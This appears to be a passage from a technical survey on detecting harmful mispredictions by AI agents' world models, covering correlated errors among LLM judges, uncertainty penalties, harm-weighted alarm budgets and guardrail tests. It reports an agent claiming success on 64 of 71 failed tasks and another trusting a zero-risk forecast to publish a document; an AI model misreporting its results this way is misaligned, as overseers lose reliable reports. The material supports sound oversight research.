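For yes-or-no forecasts, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the same formula as for two linked steps of a plan. The formula gives the chance that two models both accept the same false claim, based on how often each accepts false claims and how strongly their errors are correlated. Suppose two models each wrongly clear 20% of the volumes that are still in use. If their errors were independent, both would clear the same volume 4% of the time. With a correlation of ρ = 0.5, both would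 do so 12% of the time, so comparing the models would expose only 8 of every 20 of each model's errors. The paper reports a similar result from pairing 15 open-weight models and using probes to read whether each model took a claim to be true. Disagreement exposed 39 to 43% of the more accurate model's errors.

The loss can also be expressed as the number of independent votes to which a panel of k models is equivalent. That number is k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), the reciprocal of the averaging formula. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation, ρ, was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), *SynthAVE* (2026) and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) report similar losses.

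| Panel | Judges | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 2.6 |
| *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* | 32 | 2.0 to 2.2 |

These panels judged text instead of predicting consequences, so the exact numbers may not carry over to world models.

### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. When two models on a leaderboard of 71 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On a leaderboard of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that were both wrong chose the same answer 87%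 of the time. A majority vote of 15 models in that study was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

As models become more accurate, their mistakes seem to become more alike. Kim and colleagues found this even after controlling for company, base architecture and size. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. Mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate groups, even after correcting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Question difficulty explained little of the trend.

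Better models can make fewer shared errors in total even when their errors are more correlated. If two models are each wrong on 30% of questions and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.3, both are wrong on 15% of questions. If each model's error rate falls to 10% but ρ rises to 0.6, both are wrong on only 6%. However, disagreement between the models then exposes a smaller share of each model's errors, 36% instead of 49%.

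Pairwise correlation can also hide how often a whole group fails. Suppose three models each get half of all questions wrong, and the questions fall into four equal groups:

- In the first case, all three models are right on one group, and a different pair is wrong on each of the others. The three are never all wrong.
- In the second case, all three are wrong on one group, and a different single model is wrong on each of the others. The three are all wrong a quarter of the time.

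The correlation between any two models is zero in both cases. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found a similar gap among 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that they would all fail on 2.1%.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that even when every model is wrong, differences among their wrong answers can reveal the failure. In Kohli's main test of 1,000 items, all nine judges were wrong on 51. They chose the same wrong label on 29 of those, so an agent that trusted unanimous panels would have had no warning.

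Forecasts of real events are closer to what a planning agent needs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. This correlation overstates how much the models' knowledge gaps overlap, because Spiro measures all three models' errors on each event against the same outcome. Two people who correctly give a 50% chance of heads on every flip of a fair coin would have perfectly correlated errors.

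### Where shared errors come from

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, traced the shared error to the training data in one world model, DINO-WM, on a task where an agent must go through a door in a wall. In the released data, an action moved the agent twice as far in the images as in the recorded positions. Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised the success rate of its final plans from 39% to 82%. In a smaller test, fine-tuning on the original positions reached only 42%. If an ensemble of five models were trained on the original records, all five could learn the same contradiction.

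Separate models are also more likely to make the same mistake when they share a base model. On the larger leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that two models with the same base architecture agreed on wrong answers about 8 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs. Coming from the same company added about 7 points. In image-based world models, the shared component is often the encoder. The three predictors in *Nothing to Disagree About* used the same frozen encoder, and the paper cautions that models with learned encoders may behave differently.

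Models can also make the same wrong prediction because they all lack the same input. For example, models from five companies can all predict that nothing depends on the volume if none of them receives the backup schedule. The Push-T predictors made a related error on the slippery floor because none of them used the block's recent motion.

Finally, an agent often uses one language model both to propose an action and to predict its result. If the model proposes a deletion on the assumption that idle volumes are unused, that assumption will probably affect its prediction too. The closest evidence comes from models that grade other models' answers. Goel and colleagues found that all nine grading models they tested gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy.

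A second model isn't independent if it reads the first one's reasoning. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, estimate the risk r that an agent's output is wrong after it reads another agent's message:

r = 1 − (1 − u)(1 − αm)

Here u is the agent's own chance of making an error, m is the chance that the message is wrong, and α is the chance that the agent accepts a wrong message. A checker with u = 5% has a 31% risk of error if the planner's message has a 30% chance of being wrong and the checker accepts 90% of wrong messages. Including this inherited risk improved the AUROC for detecting errors by an average of 6% in relative terms. The method relies on each agent's report of how far it accepted a message, and that report may be wrong.

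### How a planner finds its model's errors

The best estimate among several options is usually too optimistic. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) calls this the optimizer's curse and credits the idea to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler.

Suppose an agent can choose among 100 storage changes, each of which would actually lose $50. Its world model predicts the saving from each change with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is $30. Most predictions are negative, but the largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations, or $75. On average, the highest prediction is therefore a saving of about $25, and an agent that acts on it loses $50. With 10 changes to choose from, the highest prediction would average a $4 loss, and the agent would usually do nothing. With 1,000, it would average a $47 saving.

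Now suppose the agent has five such models and picks the change with the highest average prediction. The table shows what the agent expects from that change for different correlations between the models' errors.

| Correlation ρ | Best average prediction | Typical disagreement | Prediction minus disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$16 | $30 | −$46 |
| 0.6 | +$12 | $19 | −$7 |
| 0.9 | +$22 | $9 | +$13 |
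| 1 | +$25 | $0 | +$25 |

If the five models' errors are independent, averaging their predictions is usually enough to stop the agent from making the change. When the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the agent makes the change even after subtracting the models' disagreement from the average. The error that made this change rank first is nearly the same in all five models, so they disagree about it no more than about the other 99.

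Tian and colleagues measured this kind of selection by carrying out a planner's plan after every round of its search. In each round, the planner samples 300 action sequences and moves its search towards the 30 with the best predicted results. On the wall task, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted results kept improving. The plan from round 30 failed on 52% of the problems that the planner had solved in at least one round. Signals computed from the predicted states barely separated failing plans from working ones on this task, with AUROCs of at most 0.56.

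The severity of the problem varies between systems. Of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, seven lost between 14 and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) reports that all its planners were too optimistic by similar amounts. It also reports no evidence that adding gradient-based optimisation to random sampling made the planner exploit the model more.

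*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a world model predicted the results of recorded action sequences better than those of sequences a planner had optimised against the model. The researchers carried out eight sequences of each kind from each of 300 saved situations in a simulated maze. The rank correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.41 for the recorded sequences and −0.03 for the optimised ones, and the model's average optimism was nine times as large for the optimised ones. Some of the drop in correlation may occur because the optimised sequences were closer to one another in quality, which makes them harder to rank.

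### Different models, data and prompts

Choosing models from different families makes their errors less correlated, but often not by enough to matter. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests with one type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the rate at which two models accepted the same false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so testing pairs on the task is a better way to choose a second model than simply picking one from a different family. Improving accuracy reduced shared errors more than mixing families did. Reading the models with probes instead of using their text answers cut shared errors from 13.3% to 9.1%, although the correlation didn't fall.

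Changing the prompt helps even less. *SynthAVE* found an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, and concludes that adding a new family helps more than adding a new prompt. Kohli's nine judges still gave only as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes across several prompts and two temperature settings.

Training on different data helps prevent shared errors only if the data differ in whatever causes them. When Gorbett and colleagues trained each pair's probes on separate halves of a dataset, the correlation fell by 0.04 for one type of probe and not at all for the other. Shared errors didn't change, presumably because both halves contained the same misleading patterns.

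Randomised priors are meant to make the networks in an ensemble disagree where there is little data. Each network has its own fixed random function and learns what to add to it to match the records. In cases similar to the records, the learned part compensates for the random function, so the networks agree. In other cases, training doesn't ensure this, so the predictions spread out. This could expose a poor forecast for a 2-terabyte backup when all the records are of small backups. It wouldn't help on the wall task, where the records themselves were wrong.

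Disagreement between models can detect errors well when the shared part of the error cancels. In *Wrong Together* (2026), language models predicted how people would answer survey questions. Disagreement between the models detected wrong estimates of the differences between groups with an AUROC of about 0.87, compared with 0.65 for the entropy of the pooled answers. It was less accurate at detecting wrong estimates of the levels within each group. If every model overestimates support for a policy by the same amount in two groups, the estimated difference between the groups can still be right. For a storage agent, disagreement might likewise be better at detecting errors about which of two volumes is riskier than errors about how risky either one is.

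### Entropy across several models

Semantic entropy can also cover several language models at once. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CoE*, group the sampled answers of all the models by meaning and compute:

Collaborative Entropy = average semantic entropy of the models + Σ wᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

Here pᵢ is model i's distribution over meanings, wᵢ is its weight, p̄ is the weighted average distribution, and KL is the divergence used earlier to measure ensemble disagreement. Suppose two models always answer "nothing breaks" and a third always answers "job fails". Each model's own entropy is zero, but the second term is 0.64 nats, so the agent gets a warning that it could not get from any single model's entropy. With equal weights, the two terms sum to the entropy of the pooled answers, as in the entropy split.

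On 200 trivia questions, Collaborative Entropy had an AUROC of 0.683 with two models and 0.772 with three, compared with 0.670 and 0.687 for the models' average semantic entropy. The larger gain with three models didn't lead to better decisions about which answers to reject. Discarding the most uncertain fifth of the answers raised accuracy from 37.5% to 39.4% with either measure. With two models, it raised accuracy from 57.5% to 59.3% with Collaborative Entropy and to 62.5% with average semantic entropy.

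The three models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and with only 200 questions, chance could have affected the results substantially. Collaborative Entropy also can't detect unanimous errors, because it is zero whenever all the models always give the same answer, right or wrong.

### Checks that can fail differently

A different kind of check can catch errors that similar predictors share. Tian and colleagues trained a small network on real pairs of states to estimate the total movement commanded by the actions between them. During planning, the planner applies this network to the predicted states and penalises a plan whose actions don't add up to the estimate. On the wall task, this raised success from 39% to 76%, while penalising disagreement among five predictors raised it to only 61%. With another world model and planner, the check raised success from 56% to 94%.

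The check did not significantly help planners that seldom lost solved problems, and success fell in several of those tests. A similar network in *MEND* did no better than chance at identifying wrong predictions. Tian and colleagues' task is easier, because their check only has to make bad candidates score somewhat worse than good ones during the search.

A planner also finds fewer of the model's errors when its search stays close to recorded behaviour. Liu and colleagues trained a generator to propose actions suited to the goal, then used the world model only to choose among them. On average, the best of 100 proposals ended closer to the goal than plans from gradient search of any tested length. *Back on Track* (2026) centres its search on the action that the robot's existing policy would take, which reduces but does not eliminate exploitation of the model's errors.

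Checking whether two language models contradict themselves can reveal errors they share. Gorbett and colleagues ask both models about a claim and its opposite. If both accept "a job uses this volume" and "no job uses this volume", they are wrong about the same one, even if we don't know which. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, such contradictions accounted for 30 to 78% of the errors their text answers shared, depending on the dataset. The check misses errors in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Models that all lack the backup schedule could easily make this kind of error.

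Using different models helps most when one of them is right and the agent can find out which. On a mix of benchmarks, Chen's best single model was right 92.3% of the time, and at least one of the 15 models was right 96.7% of the time. Four methods that tried to predict from the question which model to trust closed at most 9% of that gap. An agent can often do better by testing the competing predictions. If one model predicts a failed backup and four predict no damage, a query to the scheduler can show which prediction is right.

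If none of the models has access to the schedule, even models from different companies may all make the same wrong prediction, leaving the agent no disagreement to investigate. Connecting one of five models to the scheduler would help more than replacing all five with models from other companies. But a majority vote would reject that model's prediction four to one, which is another reason to investigate even when only one model predicts damage.

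## Which signals catch the mispredictions that cause harm?

A useful signal has to rank harmful mispredictions above the many errors that do no damage. Otherwise, an agent may spend most of its effort on false alarms if it investigates every warning of damage, or miss the rare deletion that matters if it investigates only the strongest warnings. In a 2026 test on a simulated robot, penalising the world model's uncertainty failed to prevent collisions, while a predictor trained on past collisions nearly halved them. There appears to be no published test of whether the uncertainty of a language agent's predictions about consequences rises before harmful mistakes.

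### How many alarms can someone check?

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, and 100 of them rest on harmful mispredictions. A signal with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate raises 80 true alarms and 990 false ones, or 1,070 in total. Only about one alarm in 13 is true, and 20 harmful actions still go ahead. If a person has time for only 100 checks, the developer needs to know what share of the harmful mispredictions the signal catches with 100 alarms, which is its recall at a fixed alarm budget.

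AUROC can hide large differences in that number. For example, signal A might put 50 of the 100 harmful actions at the very top of its list and scatter the other 50 at random, while signal B scatters all 100 at random through the top half. Both would have an AUROC of 0.75.

| Alarms allowed | Harmful actions A catches | Harmful actions B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 55 | 20 |
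| 5,000 | 75 | 100 |

Signal A is far better if a person has time for 100 checks, but Signal B is better if each check is a query that takes little compute and the agent can run it for half of its actions.

A signal can also catch most errors but few of the harmful ones. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 wrong predictions, 100 of them harmful, and a signal catches 90% of the harmless errors and 10% of the harmful ones. Its overall recall is 82%, but it misses 90 of the 100 harmful errors. This could easily happen if the signal was trained on many errors about timestamps and few about lost backups. Conformal prediction sets can similarly miss rare harms, because they guarantee coverage only on average across all predictions.

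False alarms take time to check, and acting on them can make a successful run worse. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) combined 14 uncertainty estimates to detect failed runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, and reached an AUROC of up to 0.73. Every method of intervention it tested lowered the average score of successful runs when used at a random step, by up to 0.14 for one model and 0.32 for another.

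### Weighing errors by the damage they do

A risk-coverage curve shows how well a signal works at every alarm budget. The developer uses the signal to rank actions from least to most suspicious, lets the agent carry out only the first part of the list unchecked, and calculates the average loss from those actions. Repeating this for longer and longer parts of the list gives the curve. Coverage here means the share of actions that go unchecked, not the share of prediction sets that contain the truth.

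If every error counts as a loss of 1, a signal can score well on the curve by catching common, harmless mistakes. A harm-weighted loss counts each error by the damage it does, so an action's expected loss is its chance of error multiplied by the damage an error would do. The table gives invented figures for four actions.

| Action | Chance of error | Damage if wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
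| Read an activity log | 30% | $1 | $0.30 |
| Move a volume to cheaper storage | 20% | $50 | $10 |
| Rename a folder | 10% | $5 | $0.50 |
| Delete a volume | 5% | $5,000 | $250 |

Suppose a person can check only one of the four actions. If they check the log, whose prediction is most likely to be wrong, the other three actions have an average expected loss of $86.83. If they instead check the deletion, which has the highest expected loss, the average for the other three is $3.60.

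Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, compared such rankings in a simulation with 20 repetitions of 120,000 actions each. They measured damage on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged the harm-weighted loss over coverage levels from 10% to 100%. The average loss was 0.0105 when they ranked actions by estimated chance of failure, 0.0059 by estimated damage and 0.0053 by the product of the two. In this simulation, estimated damage was much more useful than estimated chance of failure.

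They then used the rankings to decide which actions needed an automatic check, a trial in a sandbox or a person's approval. All the methods in the next table except the first used the same amount of compute. The last method weighs the remaining expected damage against the resources each intervention uses.

| How the system chose actions for scrutiny | Runs with a seriously harmful error | Runs with no failed action | Actions sent to a person |
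|---|---|---|---|
| No scrutiny | 32.8% | 29.5% | 0% |
| Chance of failure | 14.8% | 48.8% | 6.9% |
| Damage | 4.4% | 43.5% | 13.8% |
| Chance of failure × damage | 5.8% | 46.3% | 12.6% |
| Lowest total cost | 7.0% | 47.0% | 8.7% |

These results depend on how well the interventions work, which the researchers assumed instead of measuring. For example, they assumed that a person's approval removes 96% of failures. In the simulation, the most damaging actions were also the irreversible ones, and only irreversible actions could be sent to a person for approval. When an automatic check was the only intervention, ranking actions by damage instead of chance of failure lowered the rate of seriously harmful runs only from 19.3% to 15.5%.

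An estimate of damage could still help the storage agent, because the agent doesn't have to foresee the particular accident. Zhang and colleagues base their estimate on facts such as whether a tool can change data and how many records it affects. The agent could flag the deletion of the backup volume because it is permanent, even while predicting that nothing will break. But the method could miss a harmful command that looks minor, such as a settings change that silently turns off backups.

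The researchers also describe how to set a threshold with a guarantee on the average harm from unchecked actions. The developer chooses the loosest of K thresholds for which

measured loss + √(ln(K/δ) / (2n)) ≤ ε

Here n is the number of past actions below the threshold, ε is the acceptable average loss, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With 40,000 calibration records, the square-root term was about 0.010, roughly twice the true average loss of 0.0048. So the rule could not certify anything at strict limits, even though the unchecked actions met some of those limits.

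### What proper scoring rules add

A ranking is enough to choose which actions to check first, but multiplying the chance of error by the damage also requires the estimated chance to be roughly right. If the agent gave the deletion in the example a 0.1% chance of error instead of 5%, the deletion's expected loss would fall from $250 to $5, and the person would instead check the move, which has an expected loss of $10.

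Proper scoring rules test whether stated probabilities are right by giving the best average score to a forecaster who states the true probability. The log score, for example, is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not, where p is the stated probability. If a task has an 80% chance of success, stating 80% scores −0.50 on average, stating 60% scores −0.59, and stating 99% scores −0.93.

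Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, extend this to a whole run. At each step t, the agent states a probability Fₜ that the task will eventually succeed. With Y as the final result, the run's score is

Σ wₜ S(Fₜ, Y)

where S is any proper score for a single forecast and the weights wₜ are fixed in advance. By default, early steps count more. In a run of three steps, the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. This suits an agent that needs its warnings before it has done any damage.

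In a test on 201 runs of τ²-bench, Gemma 4 31B mostly stated confidences of 90%, 95% or 100%. Recalibrating them changed AUROC by only 0.01 but improved the average log score by 5.67 nats. The forecasts originally scored 5.66 nats worse than always stating the average success rate, and after recalibration they scored 0.008 nats better. Recalibration corrected the size of the probabilities, but they still contained almost no information about which runs would succeed. The log score gives an infinite penalty to a 100% forecast for a run that fails, unless the evaluator caps it, so such forecasts probably account for much of the improvement.

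A developer can also choose a proper score to suit the decision. Raghu and colleagues use a family of scores that adds up the losses of many hypothetical users, each of whom acts only if the stated chance of success exceeds their own threshold c. The weight on each threshold is proportional to c^(α−1) × (1 − c)^(β−1). With α = 20 and β = 2, the weight is greatest at c = 95%, which would suit an agent that should delete a volume only when it is at least 95% sure. However, these scores still count each run only as a success or a failure, so failing to rename a folder and destroying a database would get the same penalty unless the evaluator scored them separately.

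Unfinished runs can also distort an evaluation. In a simulated online shop, 145 of 308 usable runs reached the step limit before their outcome was known, and these were about three times as long as the completed ones. Leaving them out would probably remove many of the harder tasks. The researchers' method can include such runs, but it assumes that the reason for stopping gives no extra information about the outcome. This assumption fails if a monitor stops runs because they look dangerous.

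### Penalising uncertainty on a simulated robot

Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested whether a planner that avoids uncertainty also avoids harm. A simulated robot had to cross a 10-metre-square arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. It measured distances in 32 directions with lidar, a laser range finder, but could not directly observe how the obstacles were moving. At each step, the planner imagined 50 sequences of ten actions and took the first action of the sequence with the lowest cost. Apart from a small charge for large movements, the cost was:

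cost = predicted distance to the goal + λ × risk

Wang kept the world model and planner the same and changed only the measure of risk. The first measure was how much predictions of the next state disagreed, either across three world models or across repeated runs of one model with parts of it randomly switched off. The second came from a small network trained on about 50,000 state-action pairs, each labelled by whether the next step ended in a collision. The other two used the distance between the imagined path and the obstacles' currently observed positions.

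| Risk measure | Collisions, λ = 0 | Collisions, λ = 1 | Collisions, λ = 5 | AUROC for collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | 26% | 30% | 34% | 0.60 |
| Trained collision predictor | 26% | 16% | 14% | 0.97 |
| Time until the robot gets within 0.4 metres | 26% | 12% | 11% | not reported |
| Smallest distance to an obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% | 1.00 |

Each collision rate comes from 200 episodes, with the same starting positions and obstacles for every measure. At λ = 5, the difference between penalising uncertainty (34% collisions) and using the trained predictor (14%) was too large to plausibly be chance. The rise from 26% to 34% is less certain, because it would be only about 1.75 standard errors if the episodes were independent, though reusing the same starting positions and obstacles probably makes the comparison more precise.

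The smallest distance has an AUROC of 1.00 almost by definition, because a collision means that the distance has shrunk to nearly zero. A high AUROC can also be a poor measure of the harm that remains. The robot collided 14 times as often with the trained predictor as with the smallest distance, although the predictor's AUROC was only 0.03 lower.

### Why uncertainty and danger can part

A model is uncertain about the next state when it has little data or cannot observe enough, so its uncertainty may be low even in dangerous places, where a small movement leads to contact. For example, a robot beside a clearly visible wall may predict its next position almost perfectly, even when it is about to hit the wall. Wang measured how uncertainty correlated with closeness to an obstacle in about 50,000 visited states.

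| Location | Correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle |
|---|---|
| All visited states | 0.11 |
| Open floor | 0.04 |
| Near fixed obstacles | 0.21 |
| Near moving obstacles | −0.06 |

According to Wang, the model could predict moving obstacles fairly well once the robot had observed them, so uncertainty was low near them. Uncertainty was highest in open areas with little training data, and penalising it pushed the robot out of those areas and into narrow passages near obstacles. The correlation of −0.06 is too close to zero to show that low uncertainty indicated danger. The penalty may have done harm simply because it steered the robot using an estimate that was almost unrelated to collisions.

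Large prediction errors can also be harmless. Wang trained one kind of world model on between 25 and 400 recorded episodes. The average squared error was 70% lower with the largest dataset than with the smallest, but the collision rate stayed between 14% and 16%. In another comparison, this kind of model collided in 14% of episodes, while an ensemble of three models collided in 38% despite having a lower error.

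Wang argues that such results occur because a planner only needs to rank its options correctly. If a storage agent overestimates the saving from every action by $10, it will choose the same action, so a signal could detect that error perfectly without improving any decisions.

Wang limits the conclusion to partly observable settings where a small change can suddenly cause a large loss. Uncertainty penalties work better in fully observable tasks with smooth dynamics, which fits the earlier successes of MOPO and MOReL. Wang compared the risk measures in only one simulated arena and did not test camera images. The trained predictor also needs examples of harm, which are much easier to collect in a simulator than on a company's servers.

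Wang recommends testing every signal against recorded harm before using it, and rejecting any with a correlation below 0.3 or an AUROC below 0.65. The uncertainty penalty would have failed both tests. Passing them would not be enough, though, since signal B in the earlier example has an AUROC of 0.75 but catches only 2% of harmful actions with 100 alarms.

### Accurate predictions that miss the risky cases

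A language world model can predict harm directly. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* tested how reliably seven models do this on recorded runs. Each model received the history of a run and a proposed action, and predicted whether that action or a later one would break a safety rule. The predictions extended up to six actions ahead in office-style digital workflows and up to three in household tasks. Each label applied only to the action at that step, not to the run's earlier history.

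Accuracy often stayed fairly high as the predictions reached further ahead, while recall of risky actions fell for several models. This can happen because most actions are safe. Suppose 10 of 100 actions are risky. A model that catches 8 of them and raises 5 false alarms has 93% accuracy and 80% recall. One that catches 2 and raises 1 false alarm still has 91% accuracy, but its recall is 20%.

The decline varied by model. Qwen-AgentWorld's recall stayed comparatively steady when it judged the later action directly, without first predicting the steps in between. Some models with lower overall accuracy also had more stable recall than more accurate ones, so choosing a world model by accuracy could mean choosing one that misses more of the dangerous actions.

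Part of the decline may come from having to predict the agent's actions as well as their consequences. To say whether the sixth action will be risky, a model must also guess what the agent will do in the next five. The researchers say their test measures both abilities together.

The study also tested the predictions as a gate on live agents. In the digital workflows, the gate raised the safety scores of all four agents by between 3 and 10 points out of 100. But a higher safety score did not always mean the agent had used the prediction. When the researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B irrelevant text instead of the gate's explanations, its safety score rose by a further 3.5 points, while its task completion score fell by 10.5. When they reversed the risk predictions, its safety score reached 90.1, but its completion score dropped to 13.7. An agent that does very little breaks few rules, so a fair comparison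 has to include both harm and completed work.

A wrong prediction that an action is safe can be worse than no prediction if the agent relies on it. In one run where consulting the world model was optional, the agent treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation that it could publish a document.

The study shows that world models miss risky actions. It measured only their predictions and no separate uncertainty signal, so it doesn't show whether ensemble disagreement, semantic entropy or a probe's score would have been high for the actions they missed.

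### The closest tests of language agents

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) presents an alarm for agents that operate a desktop computer. The alarm uses only visible behaviour, such as how much the agent writes, how often it uses phrases like "different approach", and whether the screen changes unexpectedly. The agent failed 71 of 361 tasks and claimed success in 64 of those failures, so its final report was a poor signal of failure.

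The total number of tokens the agent had written detected failed runs with an AUROC of 0.802. The combined signals reached 0.828, a difference that could be due to chance. They did better as live alarms with a limit on false alarms:

| Highest false-alarm rate allowed | Failures that the token count caught | Failures that the combined signals caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 41% |
| 20% | 38% | 56% |

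At the 10% limit, the alarm typically came 31 steps before the end of the run. Signals from the agent's initial read-only inspection, before it had changed anything, predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.69.

However, Kumar and colleagues counted any task the agent did not fully solve as a failure, even if the agent did no damage. They also report that the alarm is weak on quick, quiet failures and does not resolve the agent's false beliefs. Deleting the backup volume would involve both problems, because the agent has a false belief about the volume and needs only one successful command to delete it.

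Other tests have similar gaps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) measures whether confidence predicts that a model's function call is correct, which is closer to a single action than a whole task, but some incorrect calls do no harm. Silva and colleagues' probes for coding agents come closer to detecting harm, but they detect broken programs rather than wrong predictions.

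Bouchard and Chauhan measured the success rate of the runs that remain after an evaluator sets aside those with the lowest confidence scores. With GPT-4o-mini, one score based on token probabilities worked well on retail tasks, but on telecoms tasks it left a lower success rate than setting aside runs at random would have. They caution that their results do not show whether acting on a signal during a run would prevent a harmful action, because they scored completed runs.

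Nobody appears to have measured what share of harmful mispredictions any of the main uncertainty signals for language world models catches at a fixed alarm budget. It is also unknown whether these signals rise before delayed harm, or whether acting on them would reduce harm without stopping useful work. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* found no shared collection of agent runs from different domains for comparing uncertainty estimates.

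### A direct test

A developer could test the signals directly with an agent in a sandbox, a separate copy of the system where damage does not matter:

1. **Record everything before the action.** The developer saves the consequence prediction, each uncertainty signal and the information the agent had at that point.
2. **Carry out the action in the sandbox, even if a signal raises an alarm.** The sandbox must then run long enough for delayed harm to appear. For the storage agent, that means running every job scheduled for the next month.
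3. **Label errors and harm separately.** One label records whether the prediction was wrong, and another records the cost of any damage. The developer then replays the decision with the correct prediction. If the agent chooses a safer action, the original error was a harmful misprediction.
4. **Group the harmful cases by the cause of the error.** A signal that detects unfamiliar situations may still miss a fact that every model lacks.
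5. **Compare each signal with simple baselines.** These should include the step number, the type of action and the number of tokens written so far.
6. **Switch the alarms on.** A second round of runs would show whether they reduce harm while the agent completes as many tasks as before.

The sandbox lets the developer create each kind of error on purpose:

| Cause of the error | How to create it |
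|---|---|
| Missing information | Leave the backup schedule out of the agent's input |
| Chance | Make one copy in fifty fail at random |
| Changed environment | Make the delete command bypass the recycle bin |
| Long delay | Schedule the job that needs the volume a month later |
| Wrong judgement of harm | Make the agent rate a failed backup without the policy that requires it |

The baselines should use only information available before the action. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* shows how later information can raise a baseline's score. An agent given up to six steps to answer a question succeeded in 77% of its three-step runs, but in only 13% of the runs that reached the limit. A baseline that used the run's final length, which a live agent doesn't yet know, had an AUROC of 0.645, compared with 0.562 for one that used only the current step number.

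A signal that is high for every deletion, like a probe that only recognises difficult tasks, could have a high AUROC without showing which volume should not be deleted. The developer should therefore also compare the signal on harmful and harmless deletions. Pishehvar and colleagues suggest a stronger baseline that could be used here, which scores each case by how often other similar cases had the same outcome.

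They also show that the choice of label can change the result. In their system, a small model can pass a question to a larger one. Predicting that the small model is wrong is different from predicting that the larger model would correct it, because both models may fail on the hardest questions. A storage developer should likewise record whether an available check would have prevented the harm. An alarm about the missing backup schedule helps if the agent can query the scheduler, but it may only interrupt useful work if neither the agent nor its user can find out more.

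The test would need many harmful cases. With 100 cases and a true recall of 80%, the measured recall would usually be within about 8 percentage points of the truth. Splitting those cases evenly among five causes would leave 20 for each and widen the margin to about 18 points. Getting 100 cases for each cause would take 500 harmful mispredictions, or about 50,000 actions if one action in a hundred involved a harmful misprediction. Creating the errors deliberately avoids most of that work.

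The developer would then have to correct for how common harm is in real use. In a test with 500 harmful and 500 harmless actions, a signal with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate would raise 450 alarms, 89% of them for harmful actions. If only one action in a hundred were harmful, and recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, about 7% of alarms would be for harmful actions.
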